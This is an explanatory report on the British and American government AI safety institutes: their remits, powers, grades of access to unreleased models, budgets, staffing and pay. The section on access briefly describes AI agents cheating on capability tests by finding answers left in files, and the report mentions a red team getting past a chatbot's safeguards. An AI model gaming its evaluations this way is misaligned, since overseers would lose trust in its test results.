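# Government AI safety institutes in the UK and US: money, staff and access to unreleased models

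## What the two institutes are and what access to a model means

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a government body that tests the most capable AI models. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which has had two earlier names. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Since then, several companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have let government staff test new models, often before release.

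Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and a capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. To evaluate a model's ability to break into computer networks, for example, testers write tasks that need that ability, give the model the tools a human hacker would use, let it attempt each task several times and count the successes. They then compare the count with those of earlier models or human experts. Both institutes run these evaluations for cyber-attacks and for biological and chemical weapons.

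### Where each body sits in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is in charge of British AI policy. It describes itself on its website as a research organisation that gives governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and conduct or fund research on remedies for those risks. Peter Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute also works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draws on the National Cyber Security Centre.

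The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement standards and does not regulate. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's page, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security. It also assesses foreign models, looks for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' models, and coordinates with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

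Since autumn 2026 it has been less clear who the centre reports to. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe a shift towards the White House. The centre formally remains part of NIST.

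### The names and what each change did to the remit

| Date | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | |
| June 2025 | | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 29 September to 12 October 2026 | | CAISSI |

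Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce was named after large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Its original brief was partly industrial, because the government wanted capabilities of its own and wide use of safe models. By the time ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, its work had shifted to the risks of the most advanced systems. The AI Safety Institute took over that work as a permanent body to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and share information. At its launch, the government expected it to examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to a loss of human control over AI.

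Kyle narrowed that range when he announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter ten days later, he removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and left them to other programmes in his department. He added a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on offences such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also instructed the institute to take a leading part in testing models from any source, "open or closed" (whether or not anyone can download them). Despite its new name, the institute still works on the danger of AI systems acting against human wishes. Kyle's letter still included risks "from the models themselves", and the institute lists alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend) and control among its research areas.

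The June 2025 reform of the US AI Safety Institute changed its language more than its work. In its strategic vision of May 2024, the institute aimed to advance the science and practice of AI safety. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI six tasks. One was to run evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and another was to assess adversaries' AI. A third, openly commercial and diplomatic, was to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards.

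FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged the body's main role more or less unchanged. In an opinion piece, Paulo Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's wording somewhat contradictory, because the Secretary promised both to free innovators from national security standards and to hold their systems to those standards. Both readings fit the text, which kept testing for dangerous abilities but dropped the broader vocabulary of safety.

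The centre's latest renaming resulted from an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which the White House published on 29 September 2026. In it, President Trump directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The text, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. NIST's general page on the subject, first published in 2017, is now headed *Super intelligence* and was last modified on 30 September. CNA was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, so the centre's new name dates from the fortnight after the order.

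By late November 2026 the centre's page carried the same six tasks as in June 2025, with "SI" where "AI" had stood. One further difference is small. The 2025 text twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in standards work, and the current text has "NIST staff" instead. Nothing in the new wording adds to or takes away from what the centre may test. (NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a forum of some 280 companies, universities and other organisations, is a different body. It became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* explains.)

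### What neither body can do

Neither AISI nor the American centre has the legal power to demand a model from a company or to block its release. Parliament has given AISI no powers over developers, so it needs a company's consent to get access to anything the company has not yet released.

The American centre's remit on testing is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* announced agreements of this kind and named "voluntary product improvements" as one of their purposes.

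Presidential orders have not changed this position. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but not to hand over the models, and Trump repealed it in January 2025. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to protect government systems and to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The September order on terminology places no obligations on private parties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter observed in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On the day of the September order, six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits.

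The Associated Press compared this with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. Frontier models have no such standards to meet, and the developer can choose which version the government sees, for how long and on what terms. An institute that wants to see the next model therefore has some reason not to antagonise the company that owns it. Companies also have reasons to cooperate. Government testers can bring in specialists with secret knowledge of weapons and hostile hackers, and NIST's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings.

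### The grades of access

A claim that a government "tested" a model can mean very different things. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model could break into a medium-sized company's network.

A tester with access only to the public product opens an account and types in a harmful request, as any customer could. If the model refuses, the test shows that a customer who asks plainly gets no help, but it shows little else. The tester can't easily tell whether the model is unable to help or is held back by its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that companies use to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. If the model does help, that is firm evidence of danger, but the model is already public.

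Pre-deployment access means that a company lets a tester use a model before its release. According to NIST, the two institutes ran a joint test this way when both were still named AI Safety Institute. If the results are bad, the company can still add protections or delay the release. But developers often keep adjusting a model until the day of release, so the tester cannot be sure the results apply to the released version unless the company discloses what it changed.

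**A version with safeguards switched off** attempts the break-in when given the same request. The tester can then measure the model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse, and so estimate what criminals could achieve if they got round the protections. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently supply such models. To find out how hard the protections are to defeat, the tester also needs the protected version and permission to attack it.

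Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies commonly show customers only a summary of it. If a model fails halfway through a test that asks it to break into a simulated network, a tester with the full text may find that the model had worked out the right password and the network then crashed, so the fault lies in the test. The text can also expose a false success, such as when the model found the answer in a file the testers had left behind. The American centre has a post on its research blog about this sort of cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but it is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, so a text with no sign of cheating does not prove that the model didn't cheat.

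**The weights** are the numbers a model learns in training. A tester who has a copy can run the model on government machines, train it further on hacking exercises, remove its refusals and examine its internal activity, all without the developer seeing the test questions. The tester can also judge what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and can repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so testers need no permission. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is an example. Companies with closed models guard the weights as their most valuable property.

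**The company's internal documents** include its own test results, its account of the training data, and its records of incidents and release decisions. Our tester might learn from them that the company's engineers scored twice as high as the government did by using better tools, which would show that the government's figure was too low. Documents also let an outsider check the developer's public claims about its precautions, which questioning the model cannot do. AISI lists "privileged access" to companies' development approaches among its assets, which comes closest to this grade, though the phrase does not specify which documents its staff may read.

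A company can grant these in any combination. It might provide an early version without safeguards but withhold the written reasoning, or share its documents but allow only a few days with the model.

### Why the length of the window matters

The time a company allows for testing affects the results as much as the kind of access does. Testers rarely get a model's best performance on the first try. They have to find the right instructions, connect suitable tools and use enough computing power on each attempt, work that specialists call elicitation. If they have little time for it, the model may score below its full ability.

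A short test can also miss a capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a difficult intrusion in one attempt out of twenty, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, and a hundred will all fail less than 1% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence, ten failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, while a hundred failures lower that limit to about 3%. If each attempt runs for hours, a short testing window may not have room for a hundred, whereas a patient attacker can keep trying after the release.

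Testers need much less time to show that a model can carry out a break-in than to show that it can't, because one well-documented success is proof, however short the test. A reassuring result from a brief test therefore deserves more doubt than an alarming one. The company needs time too, because if it is warned just before release, it must either delay the model or ship it as it is.

### Expertise, access and authority

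Expertise means having people who can design a good test, draw out what a model can do and recognise a flawed result. Access is the opportunity to test the right version of a model for long enough. Authority is the power to act on the results. Expertise takes money and skilled staff. Companies currently grant access, except to models that anyone can download. Only a legislature, or an executive using powers it already has, can grant authority.

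An institute can have one of these without the others. With an open-weight model, testers have nearly all the access they could want, but no government can recall the copies people have downloaded. A team of highly skilled hackers with access only to the public product may be unable to tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it. An institute with both skill and early access may find a serious danger and report it to the company, which may release the model anyway.

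AISI describes itself as combining "the authority of government" with the agility of the private sector. In practice it has standing rather than legal power, and its staff can inform ministers and support companies' own decisions about safety. The American centre is in a similar position. Its reported move towards the White House would change its influence more than its powers, and it would still have no authority of its own to stop a release. Some people who discussed the move with the Associated Press thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

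## The British institute's money, hiring and pay

Britain has spent heavily on expertise, which a government can buy more easily than it can obtain access or authority. In September 2026 an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Mint called AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models. Descriptions of its budget use five different sums. These overlap, so adding them counts some of the money twice.

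### Which years each sum covers

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million in one-off start-up funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI.

According to the Mint article, the AI Security Institute (AISI) received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million would cover more than three and a half years at that rate, so it is almost certainly a settlement for several years. It most likely comes from the spending review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29. Spread over the four years from April 2025, it would be £60 million a year, and over the three years from April 2026, £80 million a year. The institute itself states £66 million "per financial year", which is between the two. That figure is best read as an annual rate of funding, most of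 it probably from the £240 million, and not as a further grant.

A New York Times report of May 2026, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), gives a figure of £360 million. This appears to be a running total of government backing. The £100 million and the £240 million account for £340 million of it, and the report does not break down the remaining £20 million.

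The government announced the newest sum, £120 million, on 24 October 2026 in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported that the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The New York Times published its £360 million total five months before the Budget, so it does not include the new money, although the new £120 million and the earlier £240 million happen to add up to the same figure. If the New York Times total was right, the government has committed about £480 million since 2023.

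The Treasury called the £120 million "additional" and did not state how many years it covers. In the same release it gave the AI Economics Institute, a separate body, £23 million "over the next three years". If AISI's existing £66 million a year continues unchanged and the new money also covers three years, its annual funding would rise to about £106 million. If the new money covers four years, the total would be about £96 million a year. The Treasury expects the new money to pay for testing, research and the development of technical standards.

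The British technology trade association techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in the Budget (*Budget Bytes*, 2026), of which AISI gets only £120 million. The rest goes to a biosecurity initiative (£165 million), a national cyber defence programme (£60 million) and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities (£70 million). The Budget also has £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

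The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some of its own money to outside researchers. It says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants. In February 2026 it announced 60 projects under its Alignment Project and put the scheme's total funding at £27 million, including money from partners. It is unclear how much of this comes out of the £66 million.

Even so, the American centre will receive only about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual funding.

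### Priority on public computers

AISI also lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource, a national pool of machines for AI research, and in the government's programme to build a still larger supercomputer. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that AISI shares with other users, and is not part of the institute's budget. One of the machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, began operating in July 2025.

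AISI's priority on public machines matters most for open-weight models, which it can run there as often as its share of computing time allows. Closed models normally run on their developers' servers, where the developers set the limit. Turning priority into computing time also takes some work. In spring 2026 the government advertised for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* at the AI Safety Institute (the advert used the old name), whose duties included securing buildings, computing and software approvals by managing relations with other parts of government.

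### From 14 researchers to about 250 staff

In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had 14 researchers in its Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a ministerial answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. AISI later reported "over 30 technical staff", and that figure, now well out of date, was still on one of its web pages beside news from February 2026. In DSIT's accounts for the year to March 2026, published that July, its permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026).

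Less than half of the institute's staff are technical, and the rest work on policy, strategy and operations. The department put the whole institute at around 250 people in its advert for the deputy director, which closed on 6 April 2026. A month later, the New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees", which matches the number of technical staff and probably leaves out everyone else.

In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied by describing international partnerships, but gave no figures for money or staff (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

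On 12 October 2026, shortly before the Budget, the AI Security Institute had eight entries on its job board. Four were invitations to express interest rather than vacancies.

### How a civil service department hires machine-learning researchers

British government departments normally hire civil servants through fair and open competition, which means they advertise the vacancy, let anyone eligible apply and appoint the best candidate. This takes time, and AI researchers have other offers. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, notes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that recruits in the AI industry commonly go from application to first day in one week.

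Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the Civil Service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* lists AI specialists as an example, alongside staff for the Covid-19 Test and Trace scheme and the statisticians needed for each census.

For senior or highly paid posts, the department would ordinarily have to ask the Commission about each person. AISI raised this with the Commission in 2024, and together they tried out what they call class approvals. The department describes a type of job and how it will choose people for it, and the Commission approves that description before anyone knows who will fill the posts. AISI can then appoint people within those limits without asking again, but it must put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews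 and report the appointments regularly. The Commission started with a small number of posts, raised the allowance as AISI's reporting improved, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments made under the exemption at Pay Band 2 for April to September 2025. Pay Band 2 is ordinarily the rank of a director in a department. The 15 include the heads of testing and alignment, and also research and software engineers, because the Commission goes by salary as well as grade. All the appointments are temporary and run for 24 months. The list understates AISI's use of the exemption because it omits anyone below that pay level and anyone whose name the department withheld for confidentiality.

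People can also join on secondment, in which an outside employer lends them to the government. In April 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a post of 12 to 24 months as "Temporary (not fair and open)", open as a loan (from elsewhere in the Civil Service) or a secondment. None of the 15 people on the Commission's list is a secondee. It is not clear how many secondees AISI has or which employers they come from. In autumn 2025 the British and American governments also committed to exchanging staff between their two institutes.

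The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a hiring process closer to a technology company's than a ministry's. It says applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. AISI can hire almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor visas, but non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

Security vetting further limits whom the institute can hire, especially from abroad for the teams with the most secret work. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. In adverts from May 2026, the AI Security Institute reserved engineering posts in its chemical and biological team for UK nationals. An American who has just left a San Francisco company could therefore join a team that studies persuasion but not one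 that builds tests for biological weapons.

AISI also still hires through open competition. In summer 2026 it advertised for team leaders at £125,000 to £135,000 (*Workstream Lead*), using the ordinary civil service process. Candidates had to obtain security clearance and present their strategy for a research team to a panel. The department could not sponsor visas for these posts, so the ordinary process excluded many people whom AISI could have hired under an exemption.

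### Pay, and why more money may not raise it

Technical staff receive a base salary and a technical allowance. Both are paid monthly, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. The scale below comes from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert from August 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
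| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

AISI's research salaries are high for British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 in its October 2026 advert *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*. Two months earlier it had advertised for a research associate at £45,505 to £51,465, well under AISI's lowest level (Alan Turing Institute, 2026). Within AISI, the deputy director who would run recruitment, finance and security for the whole institute would start on £81,000, less than a level 4 researcher.

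AISI's salaries are low compared with those at AI companies. According to the New York Times, many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". AISI offers them things the companies can't, such as a direct line to the Prime Minister's office and early access to models from several competing developers.

Total pay has barely changed in two years. In April 2024 AISI advertised a post covering levels 5 and 6 at £105,000 to £135,000, the same limits as now. A 2025 advert, preserved on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, already had the £145,000 maximum, with a base salary of £68,770 at level 7. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a level 7 researcher gets the same pay and about £1,700 more a year in pension contributions, while prices have risen.

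AISI's pay ceiling more likely comes from what the government is willing to pay any civil servant than from the institute's budget. If AISI paid 100 technical staff the top rate, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £17 million a year, a quarter of its £66 million. The additional £120 million could therefore pay for more researchers, computing or grants, but AISI could not match a company's higher offer to a particular person unless ministers also raised the ceiling.

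### Where people go when they leave

AISI does not appear to publish a turnover rate, but the 24-month fixed terms of the 15 people on the Commission's list will end between roughly spring and late autumn 2027. To keep them, the department will need further exemptions, or they will have to win their jobs in open competition. In the meantime, the companies are free to make them offers. AISI expected its deputy director to take charge of retention as well as recruitment.

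A few leavers' destinations are public. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk adviser at AISI, now manages research programmes at the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Several of the others were leaders of AISI.

AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, became interim director general for AI in its parent department, DSIT, in autumn 2025. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. The AI news site Transformer took the appointment as a sign that the focus on national security would last (*UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete, who had advised the government on AI, helped to set up the institute and founded a technology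 start-up, took over as director, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, which reported these changes, also described DSIT as "now scrapped", but AISI's careers page still placed the institute within DSIT in late November.

The technical leadership changed at about the same time. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had previously led the governance team at OpenAI. From August 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so the institute had only part of her time. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

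In June 2026 AISI's website listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Between them they had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. In October AISI was inviting expressions of interest in the post of research director, but it did not make clear whether the new person would succeed Summerfield. By late November AISI listed Irving on its careers page as "Former Chief Scientist" and did not say where he had gone.

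None of the leavers whose next job is known went to an AI company, but they are too few, and mostly too senior, to show what a typical research engineer does at the end of a two-year term. In the second half of 2026, AISI lost its interim director, full-time chief technology officer and chief scientist, just as the government was about to increase its funding substantially.

### Staff from the companies that AISI tests

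AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies whose models it tests. One view is that the institute could not do its job without them. Drawing out a model's full ability takes experience that people gain mainly by building such models, and few civil servants have it. The results so far support this view, since testers who wanted to protect a former employer would be very unlikely to produce them. The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including those of Anthropic and Google. Its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses, took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

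The other view is that such staff bring conflicts of interest, most concretely financial ones. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic. According to the New York Times, the company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so even a small stake from that time might have grown into a fortune. Anyone who kept one would gain or lose from a government verdict on Anthropic's models. Hogarth sold his shares after he joined and called it an "expensive" choice, but the right one. It is unclear whether AISI requires its researchers to sell such shares. Its job adverts list criminal record checks, a fraud database check and security vetting, but contain nothing about shares in AI companies, though employment contracts may cover them.

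The influence of future jobs is harder to police. When a researcher's 24 months end, the companies under test are among the likeliest next employers, and they pay many times more. This might lead a tester to soften a finding. It can also encourage tough testing, because companies need people who are good at finding flaws, and a tough report demonstrates that skill. The government has some control over its most senior officials when they leave. DSIT publishes its decisions on their new jobs, including any waiting period or restriction it has imposed.

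No public evidence shows that AISI staff hired from industry have treated anyone leniently. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such leniency, since the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. Publishing more of its results and its rules on shareholdings would answer the critics better than hiring fewer people from industry, which would deprive AISI of the expertise it was set up to acquire.

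The institute's leadership already offers some protection against conflicts of interest, because none of its three directors came from the AI companies, although several technical leaders did and the chair came from technology investment. The deeper conflict is the institute's dependence on the companies for early access to models, which would be the same if all its researchers had come from universities.

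## The American centre's budget, staff and leadership

The American centre has much less money for hiring than AISI. It has lost two directors since April 2026, and the head of NIST now runs it alongside his main job.

### How the budget adds up to $15 million

Congress allotted the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It allotted the same amount for each of the two previous years, so the appropriation has not grown since the centre opened.

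The rest of the centre's money is a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal computer systems. Half of the loan plus the centre's other $10 million makes $15 million for fiscal 2026. Both Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, use that total. IFP notes that the loan predates the centre's renaming as CAISI and has a narrower purpose than its present remit. The loan pays for testing models and safeguards and for developing good practice in risk management. IFP counts it in the budget because the centre's present tasks include that work.

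The loan's second year ended on 30 September 2026. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's allocation was $10 million a year, the amount left without the loan. Unless Congress raises the appropriation or some of the loan is still unspent, the centre has a third less to spend in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2026.

The $55 million that many accounts give as the centre's budget is the total for all of NIST's research on AI and its measurement. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, for example, has $55 million in its headline and then explains how companies can work with the centre. According to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 other organisations, the $55 million includes $10 million for the centre. The other $45 million pays for AI work elsewhere at NIST, whose Information Technology Laboratory has its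 own AI programme.

Federal Budget IQ quotes the congressional negotiators' statement on how NIST should use its money. The statement requires NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and allows it to spend "up to" $10 million of that on the centre.

### The gap with Britain

Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's. At an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre gets about one-eighth of the British budget. That ratio leaves out the loan, and is exact if AISI's annual budget is £60 million rather than £66 million.

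Once AISI begins to spend its new £120 million, its annual funding could reach 13 or 14 times the centre's appropriation.

### How many people the money pays for

The centre does not appear to publish a headcount, so its growth since 2023 is hard to trace. Transformer reported in summer 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the centre. That would put the centre at fewer than about 83 people if Transformer was counting all of AISI's roughly 250 staff, or fewer than about 33 if it was counting only the 100 or so technical staff.

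IFP's cost estimates point to the lower number. IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200 per employee by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries, to get about $350,000 a person. It adds 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22. The real headcount could be higher, because support staff earn less than IFP's flat rate and other agencies can lend the centre people. Even so, it seems unlikely that the centre could employ 80.

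The same estimates leave about $1 million a year for computing, a small sum beside the public machines on which AISI has priority.

The centre's staff also have a wide range of duties. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre, including spreading AI through the economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American systems. A team of 30 that divides its time among all five can spend only part of it testing new models.

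According to Transformer, the centre is nevertheless widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its best-known staff member is Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. He helped to develop the now standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

Less is public about the other staff. Andrew Kane was the centre's chief of staff in March 2026. *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), a NIST staff page created that June, lists a research scientist on a team called Applied Systems. Smith (2026), in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, reported that the centre had invited AI experts to express interest in working there. But by November the Associated Press was reporting departures, without saying who or how many had left. In a team this size, losing a few specialists could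 end a whole line of testing.

### The cuts at NIST

In early 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed recent recruits across the federal government, and NIST lost some staff. The US AI Safety Institute was little more than a year old, so recent recruits made up much of its workforce. It is unclear how many of them the institute lost.

The administration then asked Congress to reduce NIST's funding for fiscal 2026 and cut posts in areas such as cybersecurity and privacy. Congress refused, and its funding agreement gave NIST's research division $1.25 billion, more than $542 million above the request, as Doubleday reported in *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee put NIST's total at $1.85 billion, so the centre's $10 million is about 0.5 per cent of NIST's budget.

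The administration has again proposed cuts at NIST for fiscal 2027, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The same request would give the centre $27 million, so the centre would grow while the agency as a whole shrank. The cuts could partly undermine that growth, because the centre relies on other NIST staff, whose salaries it does not pay, for its work on guidelines and standards.

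### Hiring rules and pay

The US government pays most of its office workers on a scale called the General Schedule. The top step of its highest grade, GS-15, was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. AISI's maximum of £145,000 is worth about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound, so the two governments offer researchers almost the same ordinary top salary, but the American centre can afford fewer people.

The centre may also have more room to exceed the pay ceiling. IFP argues that it needs to pay its scientists and engineers at least the GS-15 rate, and senior researchers and team leaders more. NIST can already do this by appointing people to special senior scientific posts or by using the "excepted service", the part of federal employment outside the usual competitive hiring rules. It is not clear how often the centre has done either.

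The centre can also borrow staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some other outside bodies can lend employees to federal agencies, and other agencies can lend theirs while continuing to pay them. IFP considers these arrangements piecemeal and thinks they could not sustain even a small version of the centre.

The centre also requires US citizenship and in-person work at its offices in Washington or San Francisco, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that uses a language model to check its claims. The site took these conditions from a document dated February 2026, and they are worth confirming with NIST. If they are right, the centre, unlike AISI, cannot hire the many foreign researchers who work for American AI companies.

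Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit people who can test models because they can easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reported that he wanted an organisation that can attract talented people for "tours of duty". He said that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that testing models well requires them.

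### What the work would cost

| Sum per year | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan, in fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | The amount in a House bill that would write the centre into law |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a "limited" centre |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
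| $84 million | IFP's estimate for an "equipped" centre |
| About $88 million | AISI's £66 million, at $1.33 to the pound |
| About $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate |

IFP based its two estimates on the tasks that the Commerce Secretary and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan set for the centre. It consulted organisations that evaluate models and compared its staffing assumptions with those of AISI and other bodies. A limited centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for cyber-attacks, weapons and hidden weaknesses, and send a small team to international standards meetings. An equipped centre could test more often and more thoroughly, help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI, and analyse reports of AI-enabled attacks on banks and utilities.

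IFP allots $24.6 million of the $84 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running the tests, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would cover management, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing. At IFP's rates, the whole sum would pay for about 185 people, fewer than AISI has now.

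IFP's assumption that most tests will last for many years, freeing their designers for other work, looks optimistic. The government learns very little from a test that every new model passes, and the faster models improve, the sooner the centre must replace its tests. If tests last only a year or two, the centre would have to keep paying to develop new ones, and $84 million could be too low.

IFP also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain gives AISI. This figure seems too high. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of British public spending, which is roughly £1.35 trillion a year. The same share of roughly $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $350 million. That is still more than 20 times the centre's 2026 budget, so IFP's point still holds.

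IFP has a position in this debate, since it also signed the April letter asking Congress for more money for NIST. But the president's request is within $1 million of IFP's lower estimate. IFP considers the request out of date because the administration prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed officials in spring 2026.

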